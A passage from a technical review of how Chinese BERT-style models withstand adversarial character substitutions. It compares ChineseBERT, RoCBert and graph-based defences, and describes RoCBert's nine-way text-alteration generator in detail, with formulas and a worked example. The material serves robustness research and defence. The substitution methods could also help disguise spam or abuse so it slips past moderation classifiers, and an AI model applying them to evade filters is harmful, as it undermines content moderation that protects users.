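Su and colleagues attacked ChineseBERT in the RoCBert experiments. Their own attack program mixes homophones, look-alikes, split characters and other changes. On the reviews altered by this program, ChineseBERT was 60.07% accurate and plain BERT 58.57%, while RoCBert, which had trained on altered sentences, was 81.62% accurate. ChineseBERT beat plain BERT in all 15 combinations of five tasks and three attacks, but by less than four points in 13 of them.

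Both large gains came on news headlines, where ChineseBERT scored 51.01% against 42.05% under TextFooler and 50.27% against 40.18% under Argot. Su and colleagues credit the shape and sound features. But their version of TextFooler substitutes synonyms, which seldom look or sound like the original word, so at least part of the TextFooler gain probably has another cause, such as the pretraining text.

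They also tested the models on posts from an online conversation platform, where users had disguised 90% of the toxic messages by hand. ChineseBERT classified 85.52% of the posts correctly and plain BERT 85.11%. Ernie-gram, which has no shape or sound features, did slightly better than both, at 85.94%. All the models had been fine-tuned on similar posts, which may have narrowed the differences.

The RoChBert experiments are a more direct test because Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked the models using only substitutes of similar shape or sound. On the reviews, with no cap on changes, ChineseBERT lowered TextBugger's success rate only from 97.45% to 93.25%. With changes capped at 20% of the characters, it lowered PWWS's success rate from 67.66% to 40.97%, which looks like a large gain.

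The table compares the capped success rates with those for two more models, BERT-wwm-ext and RoBERTa-wwm-ext. Neither has shape or sound features, but like ChineseBERT, both were pretrained with whole words hidden and on more text than the original BERT. Lower rates are better.

| Dataset and attack | ChineseBERT | BERT | BERT-wwm-ext | RoBERTa-wwm-ext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, PWWS | 41.0% | 67.7% | 42.9% | 44.1% |
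| Reviews, TextBugger | 42.7% | 69.3% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Film comments, PWWS | 60.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 50.8% |
| Film comments, TextBugger | 59.4% | 60.2% | 69.3% | 53.9% |
| News topics, PWWS | 23.4% | 25.6% | 21.3% | 17.0% |
| News topics, TextBugger | 36.2% | 43.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Sentence inference, PWWS | 46.2% | 42.3% | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| Sentence inference, TextBugger | 35.3% | 36.0% | 37.1% | 37.1% |

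ChineseBERT did better than BERT in seven of the eight rows, but better than BERT-wwm-ext in only four and better than RoBERTa-wwm-ext in three. Against PWWS on the reviews, it led BERT by 27 points but the other models by only two or three. Some of the apparent benefit of the features therefore probably comes from the longer or different pretraining. Against TextBugger, ChineseBERT still led by about 11 points on the reviews, but this advantage did not carry over to the news texts. Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, so chance could explain gaps of two or three points.

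Without the cap, TextBugger fooled ChineseBERT more often than BERT on three of the four datasets. The rates were 69.80% for ChineseBERT and 58.43% for BERT on news topics, 73.78% and 65.84% on sentence inference, and 92.20% and 78.75% on film comments. But it had to change more text to fool ChineseBERT. On news topics, successful attacks altered an average of 23.6% of the characters in ChineseBERT's inputs, compared with 14.9% in BERT's.

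The inference figures come from attacks on the first sentence of each pair. When Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked the second sentence, which averages only 11 characters, ChineseBERT was slightly easier to fool than BERT even under the cap (54.9% against 52.3% with the PWWS attack). They called ChineseBERT's gain in robustness "very limited" and found the model slow, because it has to look up the characters' pinyin and images every time it runs.

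### Why a model can ignore its own features

In correctly written text, a character's identity determines its shape and, unless it has several readings, its pronunciation. The glyph embedding therefore gives the model almost no information that it could not learn from the character embedding. It can still improve accuracy by letting the model apply what it learns about one character to related ones. For example, 河 and 湖 share some pixels, so training on one can slightly improve the representation of the other. Sun and colleagues similarly describe the features as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

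In altered text, the written character differs from the intended one. ChineseBERT gets almost no training on this, because nearly all the characters visible during pretraining are correct and the model can rely on their character embeddings. As in BERT, a few characters are replaced at random, but the replacements seldom resemble the originals. If the model learns anything from them, it is that the pinyin of an out-of-place character doesn't help identify the right one.

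When an advertiser writes 薇信 for 微信 ("WeChat"), the pinyin embedding of 薇 matches that of 微 exactly and the glyph embedding may match in part, but the character embedding is as misleading as it was in BERT. The fusion layer adds the three contributions. Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning on clean reviews rewards the model for preferring the sound when the sound and the character point to different words.

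An experiment by Su and colleagues fits this explanation. They pretrained small versions of RoCBert, which also has shape and sound features. A version trained only on masked-word prediction scored 33.75% under Argot on news headlines, and one that also learned to match sentences with their altered forms scored 44.59%.

### What probing studies found

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's frozen embeddings to find out what they encode. In *Investigating Glyph-Phonetic Information for Chinese Spell Checking*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) built one probe for shape and one for sound. The shape probe predicted whether one character contains another as a component, as 称 contains 尔. Its accuracy was 48.5% with random embeddings, about chance, compared with 75.2% with BERT, 75.9% with RoBERTa and 75.5% with ChineseBERT.

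BERT's score is surprising for a model that never sees a character's shape. It probably does well because characters that share a component often have related meanings and so appear in similar contexts. ChineseBERT's images did not measurably improve the score on this test. However, sharing a component is only a rough measure of visual similarity, and the probe could not show whether a model connects 此 with 比.

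The pronunciation probe tested whether a model's embeddings reveal if two characters have the same pinyin, ignoring tone. Most models, including BERT, scored near 50%, while ChineseBERT did clearly better. Its embeddings therefore contain information about pronunciation, so a lack of it cannot explain ChineseBERT's weakness against homophones.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then tested whether models use this information when they correct misspellings. In one of their examples, a writer who wants to see (见) a grandmother writes 贝 ("seashell") instead. The context also allows 接 ("pick up"), and only the shape of 贝 points to 见. They first hid the wrong character and collected the set A of sentences in which the model ranked some wrong character above the right one. They then showed the misspelling and collected the set B in which the right character came out ahead. Their measure, the Correction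 with Misspelled Character Coverage Ratio (CCCR), is the share of A that also belongs to B:

CCCR = |A ∩ B| / |A|

A high ratio means seeing the misspelling helps the model where context alone had failed. Random guessing would give 15.6%. The table shows the ratio before and after training on spelling correction, and the F1 score for correcting whole sentences after training. The training data excluded every pair of wrong and right characters that also occurred in the test.

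| Model | CCCR before training | CCCR after training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.6% | 41.7% | 33.3 |
| RoBERTa | 28.2% | 36.1% | 32.3 |
| ChineseBERT | 31.2% | 40.3% | 33.2 |
| PLOME | – | 80.8% | 39.7 |
| ReaLiSe | – | 78.1% | 28.1 |

ChineseBERT used the misspelled character no better than BERT did. PLOME and ReaLiSe, two models designed for spelling correction, scored about twice as high. PLOME's pretraining replaces the characters to be predicted with similar ones, and the model has to predict the right character and its pronunciation, so it cannot do the task well without using the resemblance. But its list of similar characters may have included pairs from the test, and removing those pairs from the later training would not undo that earlier exposure. ReaLiSe's low F1 shows that a model can detect a resemblance without correcting many sentences.

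In the original benchmark, 799 of the 824 test pairs also occurred in the training data. Removing the shared pairs lowered ChineseBERT's ratio from 96.8% to 40.3% and its F1 score from 74.6 to 33.2. Most of the apparent skill at using sound and shape was memory of particular pairs.

Glyph features are more useful for characters that a model has never learned. In *CNM-BERT*, Wu and Yan (2026) tested how well several models identify a character's layout, such as left-right or top-bottom. For characters missing from the vocabulary, models that represent characters only by vocabulary number scored at most 14.0 out of 100, while ChineseBERT scored about 66. Wu and Yan's own model, which builds each character's embedding from a tree of its components, scored 76.0. On randomly selected characters, the number-only models scored 88.6 and 89.4. An attacker usually picks a substitute that readers know,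 so the model has a well-trained embedding for it and the glyph features help less.

### Training that depends on the features

Developers of spelling correctors have since tried to use sound and shape. According to the survey *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025), SCOPE has a second output component that predicts each character's pronunciation, and its training gives more weight to errors between similar-sounding characters. ReaLiSe uses gates to vary the mixture of meaning, sound and shape from case to case, whereas ChineseBERT's weights are fixed. *Disentangled Phonetic Representation for Chinese Spelling Correction* (2023) argues that SCOPE merges text and sound without enough direct interaction between them, and proposes learning the sound representation separately.

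*Exploring the Usage of Chinese Pinyin in Pretraining* (2023) takes a similar approach to general pretraining. Its model, PmBERT, processes characters and pinyin in parallel, and the pretraining tasks require it to combine the two. Wang, Xu and Shang report that PmBERT was more robust than the leading models of the time on text with added same-sound errors and on a public error-correction dataset. Those tests cover the kind of error the model was built for, and provide little evidence of how it handles look-alikes or split characters.

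## RoCBert: pretraining on altered sentences

Like ChineseBERT, RoCBert takes the shape and sound of each character as input, but it also learns during pretraining to match altered sentences with their originals. Su and colleagues at Tencent's WeChat AI group and Saarland University presented it in May 2022. They thought adversarial training during fine-tuning came too late, because there are often too few labelled examples to cover every kind of alteration. The review task in their tests, for example, had only 2,000 labelled examples. Pretraining text needs no labels, so developers can use a program to alter as much of it as they want.

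### Nine ways to alter a sentence

The program can make nine kinds of change:

| Change | How the program makes it |
|---|---|
| Homophone substitution | Picks a random character with the same pinyin, ignoring tone |
| Glyph-similar substitution | Looks up a similar character in a table from the Kanji Database Project |
| Character splitting | Looks up the parts in a dictionary of 17,803 splits |
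| Synonym | Replaces a noun or adjective with a word whose similarity score exceeds 0.75 |
| Replacement by pinyin | Writes the syllable in Latin letters without the tone |
| Look-alike symbol | Exchanges a symbol for a similar one, such as *i* for *1* |
| Insertion | Puts a random character from the vocabulary to the left or right |
| Swap | Exchanges a character with its neighbour |
| Deletion | Removes the character |

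The first five types of change work only on Chinese characters. The other four work on any symbol, so the program can also alter Latin letters that an earlier change produced.

Su and colleagues judged by manual annotation that 15% was the highest share of characters they could alter without making a text harder to read. For a sentence of ℓ characters, the program draws a random number ε from a normal distribution and turns it into n, the number of characters to alter:

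ε ~ N(max(1, 0.15ℓ), 1)

n = min(max(round(ε), 1), ℓ)

The distribution has a mean of 15% of the sentence's length, or one character if the sentence is very short, and a standard deviation of one character. The second line rounds the result and keeps it between one character and the whole sentence.

The program favours characters in informative words. It deletes each word in turn and records the change in the loss of a separate Chinese language model, which measures how badly that model predicts the text. If L(w) is the change for word w, and |w| is the number of characters in w, the chance of choosing a character c in that word is

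p(c) = e^L(w) / (|w| · Σⱼ e^L(wⱼ))

The sum runs over all the words in the sentence. Dividing by |w| splits each word's probability equally among its characters. Argot also deletes words to find the important ones, but it measures the effect on the classifier under attack. RoCBert's generator needs no classifier, so it can alter text before anyone has chosen a task.

The program can also apply several changes to the same character, one on top of another. The probability that it makes k changes is

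P(k) = q(1 − q)^(k−1), with q = 0.7

At each step, it picks at random from the changes that apply to the output of the previous step.

### A 20-character sentence

For example, the invented hotel review 这家酒店的房间很干净但是早餐实在太难吃了 ("This hotel's rooms are clean, but the breakfast is really awful") has 20 characters, so ε has a mean of 3 (15% of 20). After rounding, the program alters one character 7% of the time, two 24%, three 38%, four 24%, five 6%, and six or more under 1%. The standard deviation is one character at any length, so the share of altered characters varies much less in long texts. In a text of 100 characters, the program almost always alters between 13 and 17.

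To illustrate the choice of characters, suppose that deleting 难吃 ("awful") raises the loss by 2 and deleting 干净 ("clean") raises it by 1.5. Deleting 酒店 ("hotel"), 房间 ("room") or 早餐 ("breakfast") raises it by 1, and deleting any of the other seven words leaves it unchanged. The sum in the formula is then

e² + e^1.5 + 3e + 7 ≈ 27.0

The word 难吃 has a 7.39/27.0, or 27%, chance of being chosen, which gives each of its two characters a 13.7% chance. Each character of 这家 ("this") has a 1.9% chance. If the program chose evenly, every character would have a 5% chance.

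A chosen character gets one change with a probability of 70%, two with 21%, three with 6.3%, and four or more with 2.7%, which averages 1.43 changes. If the program has chosen three characters, the chance that at least one of them gets more than one change is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Suppose it has chosen 净, 餐 and 难. One possible result is

这家酒店的房间很干静但是早cαn实在太又隹吃了

Here 静 is a homophone of 净 (both *jìng*), and 又隹 is 难 split into its halves. The program changed 餐 to *can* and then replaced the *a* with a Greek alpha. A Chinese reader can still work out the complaint.

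Deletion, however, can reverse the meaning of a phrase such as 不好 ("bad"), and the training still treats the original and altered sentences as equivalent. Choosing informative words may make this more likely, since a negation can matter a great deal to a sentence. If all nine changes are equally likely, about 30% of sentences with three altered characters lose at least one to deletion at the first step. Su and colleagues did not train versions that left out particular kinds of change, so it is unclear whether the model would do better without deletion.

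### Shape and sound

RoCBert gets its glyph embedding from a 32-by-32-pixel image of each character, drawn in the SimSun font for Chinese and Arial for other symbols. ResNet18, an existing image-recognition network, converts the image into a list of numbers. Its own weights stay frozen, and a matrix M that can be trained adapts the output:

V(c) = LayerNorm(Mᵀ · ResNet18(image of c))

LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. Before the main pretraining, Su and colleagues trained M separately to bring the glyph embeddings of a character and its altered form close together. The altered form was a similar-looking character, a similar-looking symbol or the character split into two parts. For a split character, they added the embeddings of the parts and trained M to move the sum towards the embedding of the original, for example V(禾) + V(斗) towards V(科). ChineseBERT's glyph layer was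 not trained in this way to learn which characters look alike.

The phonetic embedding of a Chinese character is the sum of the embeddings of the letters in its pinyin:

P(科) = P(k) + P(e)

A character's phonetic embedding is the sum of the embeddings of its pinyin letters. Latin letters in a text have the same embeddings, so if a writer types *ke* for 科, the two letters together carry the same phonetic information as the character. But a sum ignores the order of the letters. Su and colleagues argue that the letters alone usually identify a syllable, but syllables ending in *-uo* and *-ou* are an exception. For example, 国 (*guó*, "country") and 狗 (*gǒu*, "dog") get the same phonetic embedding.

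ChineseBERT's mixture of embeddings is fixed, whereas RoCBert lets the early part of the network read the sentence first and then adds shape and sound in a single layer. If H is a character's representation at that point, the layer replaces it with a weighted average:

H′ = (w₁H + w₂P + w₃V) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

The model computes the three weights from H and the features, using learned matrices. It can therefore give the sound of 薇 more weight before 信, where the writer probably means 微信 ("WeChat"), than in the name of a plant. The rest of the network is an ordinary BERT. The base version adds the features in layer 1 and the large version in layer 3, counting from 0.

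### Matching a sentence with its altered copy

The pretraining combines BERT's masked-word prediction with contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of matched texts together and pushes those of others apart. For each sentence sᵢ in a batch, the matched text is its altered copy s̃ᵢ, and the other sentences in the batch serve as contrasts. The contrastive loss is

L(i) = −log [ e^(sim(sᵢ, s̃ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sim(sᵢ, sⱼ)/τ) ]

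The function sim is the cosine similarity of two sentence representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The loss falls as a sentence becomes more similar to its altered copy and less similar to the other sentences. Because the constant τ is set to 0.01, raising a similarity by 0.05 multiplies its exponential term in the loss by e⁵, or about 148. Training therefore concentrates on the few sentences that the model is most likely to confuse with the original.

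Masked-word prediction uses both single characters and whole words, and the two losses have equal weight. The base model has 12 layers and is about the same size as BERT. Su and colleagues trained it on 64 graphics processors for 600,000 steps, with about 4,000 sentences in each batch. The training text came from a two-terabyte collection that included Chinese Wikipedia and web pages.

Unlike ChineseBERT's pretraining, contrastive training rewards the model for using shape and sound. But the model doesn't have to identify every altered character. About 85% of the characters in a sentence are usually unchanged, and few other sentences in the batch are likely to resemble it closely, so the model could often find the match by giving less weight to characters that don't fit the context. That may be enough to identify a headline's topic, but when the altered word in a review expresses the reviewer's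 opinion, the model has to recover the word's meaning.

### Accuracy under attack

Su and colleagues fine-tuned RoCBert and the comparison models on unaltered text for five tasks. They then attacked each model with TextFooler (rebuilt with Chinese synonyms), Argot and their own generator, changing at most 20% of the characters. The table shows accuracy in percent for plain BERT, then RoCBert, both base size.

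| Task | Unaltered | Own generator | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (ChnSentiCorp) | 91.16 / 91.45 | 58.57 / 81.62 | 62.29 / 83.11 | 46.65 / 68.40 |
| News headlines (TNEWS) | 56.84 / 58.64 | 53.76 / 57.14 | 42.05 / 52.05 | 40.18 / 52.21 |
| Question matching (AFQMC) | 74.07 / 75.48 | 72.04 / 74.11 | 57.69 / 62.95 | 51.24 / 62.16 |
| Keywords of abstracts (CSL) | 81.83 / 83.83 | 78.28 / 82.56 | 61.06 / 69.29 | 52.40 / 63.07 |
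| Sentence inference (CMNLI) | 80.53 / 81.27 | 69.57 / 74.14 | 50.21 / 59.95 | 45.52 / 55.17 |

RoCBert's largest gains over BERT were on the reviews, about 23 points under the team's own generator and 22 under Argot. It still misclassified nearly a third of the reviews under Argot. On unaltered text, RoCBert was the most accurate of the six base models on four of the five tasks. Ernie-gram was the most accurate on the fifth, sentence inference, at 82.22%.

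The generator lowered BERT's score on headlines by only three points, so RoCBert had little loss to recover. Su and colleagues explain that a headline's topic depends on the whole sentence, whereas one word often decides whether a review is positive. Argot and TextFooler lowered scores more because they look for the words that most affect the model. On headlines altered by Argot, RoCBert beat BERT by 12 points but ChineseBERT by only 1.9 (52.21% against 50.27%). RoCBert was already a point ahead of ChineseBERT on unaltered headlines, so only about half of that 1.9-point lead reflects greater robustness.

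Making the competing models larger didn't make them robust. Under TextFooler, the base version of MacBERT, a variant of BERT, scored 63.18% on the reviews, and the large version scored 45.75%. The base version of RoCBert scored 83.11%, and the large version scored 85.74%. Su and colleagues tested only one large competing model per task, so this is weak evidence about model size in general.

### Messages from real users

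To test RoCBert on alterations made by people, Su and colleagues labelled 50,000 messages from an online conversation platform and found 2,000 toxic ones, such as junk advertisements, pornography and abuse. They added 2,000 harmless messages and used a tenth of the total, about 400, for the final test. RoCBert's F1 score was 86.42, compared with 84.29 for Ernie-gram, the best rival of the same size. RoCBert's precision, the share of flagged messages that were toxic, was 89.26% against 87.43%, and its recall, the share of toxic messages flagged, was 83.14% against 81.38%.

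RoCBert's reported F1 doesn't match its precision and recall, which give 86.1. The other models' reported scores do match theirs. RoCBert leads with either value, but the lead is small for a test of this size. With about 200 toxic messages, its higher recall means it caught only three or four more. The large RoCBert led the large Ernie-gram by a similar margin, 87.20 to 85.64.

The gap may be narrow because all the models could learn the platform's common disguises during fine-tuning. Models would also learn them in a real moderation service that had labelled examples from its users, so this test is probably a better guide to RoCBert's practical value than the attacks on the reviews, though it covers only one platform.

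### What each part contributed

Su and colleagues trained smaller versions of RoCBert, each with one part changed. Each version made a single pass over one million texts before fine-tuning on the headlines. These versions had much less training than the full model, so their scores are lower throughout.

| Version | Unaltered | Own generator | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 55.38 | 52.23 | 47.72 | 44.59 |
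| Masked-word prediction only | 54.63 | 48.58 | 38.63 | 33.75 |
| Contrastive loss only | 54.97 | 50.73 | 41.80 | 39.25 |
| No shape features | 53.35 | 51.20 | 45.45 | 41.86 |
| Shape features without their own pretraining | 53.29 | 51.18 | 44.42 | 40.08 |
| No sound features | 54.71 | 51.18 | 46.02 | 42.08 |
| Subword units for pinyin and other non-Chinese text | 55.40 | 48.64 | 38.19 | 35.67 |

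The training on altered sentences mattered most. Under Argot, removing either the shape or the sound features lowered the score by less than three points, while removing the contrastive loss lowered it far more. Training with either loss alone did worse than training with both, even on unaltered headlines. Su and colleagues did not train a version with neither shape nor sound features, so the table doesn't show how well contrastive training would work on a plain BERT. The two features may partly substitute for each other, since many Chinese characters that share a component also sound alike.

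Under the Argot and TextFooler attacks, the model did worse with shape features that had no pretraining of their own than with no shape features. Su and colleagues concluded that the model struggles to learn useful features from the images unless it first learns which characters look alike. Separate pretraining for the sound features was unnecessary. The team reports a very marginal improvement from adding it, but in their table accuracy under Argot fell from 44.59% to 43.56%.

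The subword version differed from the full design only in its tokenizer for pinyin, numbers and foreign words. The full design reads them one symbol at a time, while the subword tokenizer groups letters into frequent chunks learned from clean text converted to pinyin. The subword version did as well as the full design on unaltered headlines but lost almost nine points under Argot. Changing one letter can break a familiar chunk into unfamiliar pieces, whereas a model that reads single letters still recognizes the other letters.

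Where the model adds shape and sound mattered much less. Moving this step from layer 1 to layer 0, 4, 7 or 10 lowered accuracy under Argot by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Joining the three embeddings before the first layer, as ChineseBERT does, lowered it by 0.75 points. Su and colleagues did not report how much results vary between training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

RoCBert also tested changes to the generator. Altering 15% of the characters worked best among shares from 5% to 25%. Choosing characters with equal probability, regardless of how informative they were, made the model clearly less robust. Another version replaced the generator with SimCSE, a 2021 method that alters no text. SimCSE runs the same sentence through the network twice, switching off different random parts each time, and uses the two outputs as the matched pair. This rarely helped against the attacks,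 so the benefit seems to depend on showing the model realistic alterations.

### Were the test attacks unknown?

Su and colleagues describe the tests on the five tasks as measuring generalization to unknown attacks, and say that RoCBert is unaware of the algorithm used to test it. This isn't true when the test uses their own generator, which also produced the altered sentences for pretraining. The test sentences were new, but the program and its lists of substitutes were the same, so the 81.62% on the reviews shows how well RoCBert handles the kind of noise it was trained on.

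Argot and TextFooler are better tests, because neither was used in pretraining. But neither makes a kind of change that RoCBert hadn't seen, since the generator has a counterpart for each of Argot's five kinds of variant and for TextFooler's synonyms. Some of Argot's substitutes would still have been new to RoCBert, such as words that confuse *an* with *ang*, because the generator's homophones differ at most in tone.

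If RoCBert had mainly learned the patterns its own generator produces, its advantage over BERT should be unusually large when that generator is used for the attack. The table shows how much less accuracy RoCBert lost than BERT, as a share of BERT's loss. On the reviews, for example, the generator's attack lowered BERT's accuracy by 32.6 points and RoCBert's by 9.8, so RoCBert's loss was 70% smaller.

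| Task | Own generator | Argot |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 70% | 48% |
| News headlines | 51% | 61% |
| Question matching | 33% | 42% |
| Keywords of abstracts | 64% | 29% |
| Sentence inference | 35% | 25% |

RoCBert's advantage was larger on the generator in three tasks and larger on Argot in two. Some of what it learned therefore carries over to a different attack program, but on the reviews and abstracts its results on the generator overstate how much. On headlines and question matching, the generator lowered BERT's scores so little that the percentages are based on differences of one or two points.

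The same problem affects the comparison with adversarial training, in which RoCBert did about as well as rival models trained on output from the test attack. When the attack was the team's own generator, RoCBert had trained on its output too, so the rivals had no special advantage. The result is better evidence for RoCBert when the attack was Argot or TextFooler, because only the rivals had trained on output from those programs.

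Adversarial training made RoCBert even more robust, so the two methods can be combined. Pretraining takes a lot of compute but happens only once, and the model can then be used for many tasks, while adversarial training needs labelled data and an attack program for each task. For a developer who already has a pretrained robust model, adding adversarial training during fine-tuning takes fewer resources than pretraining.

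### Later tests of RoCBert

The public version of RoCBert differs from the one in the paper. The team released its pretraining code, and in November 2022 the model was added to the Transformers library of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The settings file there lists a vocabulary of 21,128 units, compared with 16,224 in the paper, and has the model join the three embeddings at the input, the simpler design that did slightly worse in the small-scale tests. The example command in Su and colleagues' code also sets the share of sentences to alter at 10%, whereas the paper describes an altered copy of every sentence. Results from later tests of the public model may therefore not apply exactly to the system in the paper.

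The most detailed re-test of RoCBert is in *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (Xiong, Qing and colleagues, 2024), which uses it as a baseline for a new method. Xiong and colleagues ran Argot on the headlines and the question-matching task, and included two of the same rival models. The table compares the scores under attack. Su and colleagues measured accuracy, while Xiong and colleagues measured F1 averaged over the classes, so only the gaps between models within a column are comparable.

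| Model | Headlines, Su and colleagues | Headlines, Xiong and colleagues | Questions, Su and colleagues | Questions, Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-wwm | 40.76 | 49.63 | 51.05 | 59.43 |
| MacBERT | 41.94 | 51.54 | 50.78 | 61.50 |
| RoCBert | 52.21 | 51.83 | 62.16 | 62.07 |

In the original tests, RoCBert led MacBERT by more than ten points on both tasks. In the re-test, it led by only 0.3 points on the headlines and 0.6 on the questions. RoCBert's own scores barely changed, and the gap shrank because the rival models scored much higher. The re-test may have used a milder form of Argot, but that should have raised RoCBert's scores too, unless the re-test also used a weaker version of RoCBert. The published results don't show why the gap shrank, but they are a reason to doubt that RoCBert's large lead under Argot is stable.

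RoCBert kept a clearer lead in some of the other tests. Xiong and colleagues also attacked the headlines with a program that uses homophones, similarly shaped characters and pinyin, and RoCBert scored 54.88 against MacBERT's 52.34. On the question-matching task, the two models were almost level under the same attack, at 67.11 and 66.75. The team then tested the models on real phone notifications, including messages from fraudsters, 90% of which were disguised. RoCBert reached an F1 score of 85.94, MacBERT 84.74 and BERT-wwm 82.76. The gap between RoCBert and MacBERT resembles the two-point lead Su and colleagues found on their own toxic messages.

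*Learning from Mistakes*, a separate comparison of Chinese models on ordinary and altered texts, found that RoCBert did relatively well on unaltered headlines and sentence inference. Tests of RoCBert on real typing errors are harder to find. Si and colleagues did not include it in the READIN experiments, where people retyped or dictated the test sentences. The resulting errors often replace whole words, such as 历程 ("course") for 里程 ("mileage"), whereas RoCBert's generator picks homophones at random, one character at a time.

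Xiong and colleagues also question whether robustness from pretraining lasts through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean text changes the model's weights and gives it no practice with altered characters. Su and colleagues' results show that much of the benefit survives on their five tasks, including the headlines with 50,000 training examples and the inference task with 390,000. They did not measure robustness before and after fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning reduces it.

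## Graphs of confusable characters: AdvGraph, RoChBert and CHANGE

RoCBert needed 600,000 pretraining steps to learn from examples which characters writers substitute for one another. Much of this knowledge already exists in pronunciation tables and stroke dictionaries, and a developer can give it to a model directly as a graph. Each node is a character, and an edge joins two characters that look or sound alike. A program turns each node into an embedding, so that closely linked characters get similar embeddings, and the developer adds these to the model's existing embeddings.

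Jiang, Gao and colleagues believe their paper *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping* (2019) was the first to use such embeddings against Chinese spam. Their graph links 25,949 characters by three kinds of code. Pinyin with tones provides about 1.5 million relations. A stroke code, which writes each character as a string of digits, one per stroke in writing order, provides 374,000. Zhengma, which assigns letters to larger components, provides 5.8 million.

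The codes let a program measure how alike two characters look by comparing strings. The stroke codes of 裸 ("naked") and 课 ("course") are 4523425111234 and 4525111234. Both end in 25111234, the eight strokes of their common component 果. The program scores such overlaps by the longest shared run and the longest shared sequence with gaps allowed. The Zhengma codes of the two characters are WTKF and SKF, which share two of their five distinct letters, an overlap of 0.4.

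Characters in this graph have 297 relations on average, and the most connected one has 2,332. A filter that treated every relation as a likely substitution would flag almost any text, so the embeddings have to separate useful relations from noise.

### From a graph to embeddings

The usual way to compute the embeddings is node2vec, which Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, designed for networks in general. The program starts at a node and repeatedly steps to a neighbour, which produces a sequence of nodes much like a sentence. It then applies the skip-gram method from word embeddings to these sequences, so each node's numbers have to predict the nodes near it on the walks. If f(u) is the embedding of node u and N(u) the set of nodes that the walks found near it, training maximizes

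Σᵤ Σₙ∈N(u) log Pr(n | f(u)), where Pr(n | f(u)) = e^(f(n)·f(u)) / Σᵥ e^(f(v)·f(u))

The sum over v covers every node in the graph. Two characters that often occur near the same other characters on the walks get similar embeddings, even if no edge connects them.

Two settings, p and q, control the walk. For example, a walk that has just moved from 微 to 薇 might have three neighbours to choose from, with equal edge weights: 微, 威 (also *wēi*, and also a neighbour of 微) and 蔽, a look-alike of 薇 with no link to 微. The weight is 1/p for going back to 微, 1 for moving to 威 and 1/q for moving to 蔽. If p and q are both 1, each move is equally likely. With p = 4 and q = 0.5, the weights are 0.25, 1 and 2, so the walk returns to 微 8% of the time and goes to 蔽 62% of the time. A low q takes the walk far from its start and groups characters by cluster, while a high q keeps it nearby, which tends to group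 nodes that play the same role in the network, such as hubs, wherever they are.

Grover and Leskovec took ten walks of 80 steps from each node and used embeddings of 128 numbers. For a graph of 3,000 characters, these settings produce 30,000 walks and 2.4 million steps, far less text than the billions of characters in a language model's pretraining data.

### StoneSkipping's results

Jiang and colleagues used node2vec only as a baseline. Their method adds 500 "variation families", each a probability distribution over characters, much as a topic model describes a topic by its likely words. It assigns every character on a walk to a family and learns embeddings for characters and families together. This is meant to strengthen substitutions that recur across the graph and weaken accidental ones.

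The model then combines a character's graph embedding G with T, an ordinary embedding of its meaning, through a gate:

N = P ⊙ T + (1 − P) ⊙ G

P is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from G and T, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. The gate can therefore give more weight to the meaning for one character and to the graph for another. A two-layer LSTM processes the combined embeddings in both directions, and a small convolutional network classifies the text.

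The test was demanding because altered characters appeared only at test time. The table shows accuracy on roughly 49,000 text messages and 37,000 product reviews, about half of them spam.

| Embedding | Text messages | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning only (skip-gram) | 80.7% | 69.3% |
| Pycorrector, then classification | 78.2% | 68.8% |
| Graph only, node2vec | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Graph only, variation families | 83.9% | 81.2% |
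| Full StoneSkipping model | 85.1% | 85.4% |

Graph embeddings alone beat embeddings of meaning alone, by ten points or more on the reviews. Adding the families to plain node2vec helped little, and most of the remaining gain came from combining graph, meaning and context. Jiang and colleagues did not test the same texts with their original characters restored, so the table doesn't show how many of the full model's errors come from the alterations rather than from the difficulty of spotting spam.

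### AdvGraph: 3,000 characters and a cleaner graph

AdvGraph, which Li and colleagues published two years later, has far fewer nodes, only 3,000 common characters, and uses node2vec without the families. A sound-based edge joins two characters if their pinyin is identical or becomes identical when one letter is removed. This covers the regional confusions *shan*/*san* and *ying*/*yin*, but not *nan*/*lan*, where one letter replaces another.

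For shape, the team drew each character as a 24-by-24-pixel image and trained a convolutional network to compare the images. The training data were 10,000 hand-labelled triplets, each with a character x, a similar one x⁺ and a dissimilar one x⁻. If h(x) is the network's output for x, the loss is

L = Σ max(0, ‖h(x) − h(x⁺)‖² − ‖h(x) − h(x⁻)‖² + α)

A triplet adds nothing to the loss once the dissimilar character is at least the margin α farther from the anchor than the similar one is. Each character then gets an edge to the ten characters whose image embeddings are closest to its own.

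Li and colleagues chose graph embeddings partly because they can capture indirect links between characters. For example, spammers often write 崴 for 微, as in 微信 ("WeChat"). AdvGraph has no edge between the two, but both appear near some of the same characters on the walks, so their embeddings can still be similar. A lookup table of direct neighbours would miss the pair.

The classifier processes the node embeddings and the meaning embeddings in separate networks and joins the outputs, as in TextShield's intermediate fusion. Building the graph takes no labelled task data, so a developer can build it once and reuse it.

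AdvGraph reduced accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.2 points. It raised the BiLSTM classifier's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4% on shopping-site advertisements and from 85.1% to 86.4% on film comments. It helped much more on text that users had altered by hand. On 1,000 altered film comments, TextCNN's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 85.7%, close to the 87.2% it reached on ordinary comments. All of these comments were negative and all the altered advertisements were spam, so, as with TextShield, the test could not measure false alarms.

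As with the BiLSTM classifier, AdvGraph cut the success rate of TextBugger's adaptive attack against TextCNN from at least 70% to a little over 40%. That is a large drop for small classifiers trained without altered text.

### RoChBert: a larger graph, added after BERT

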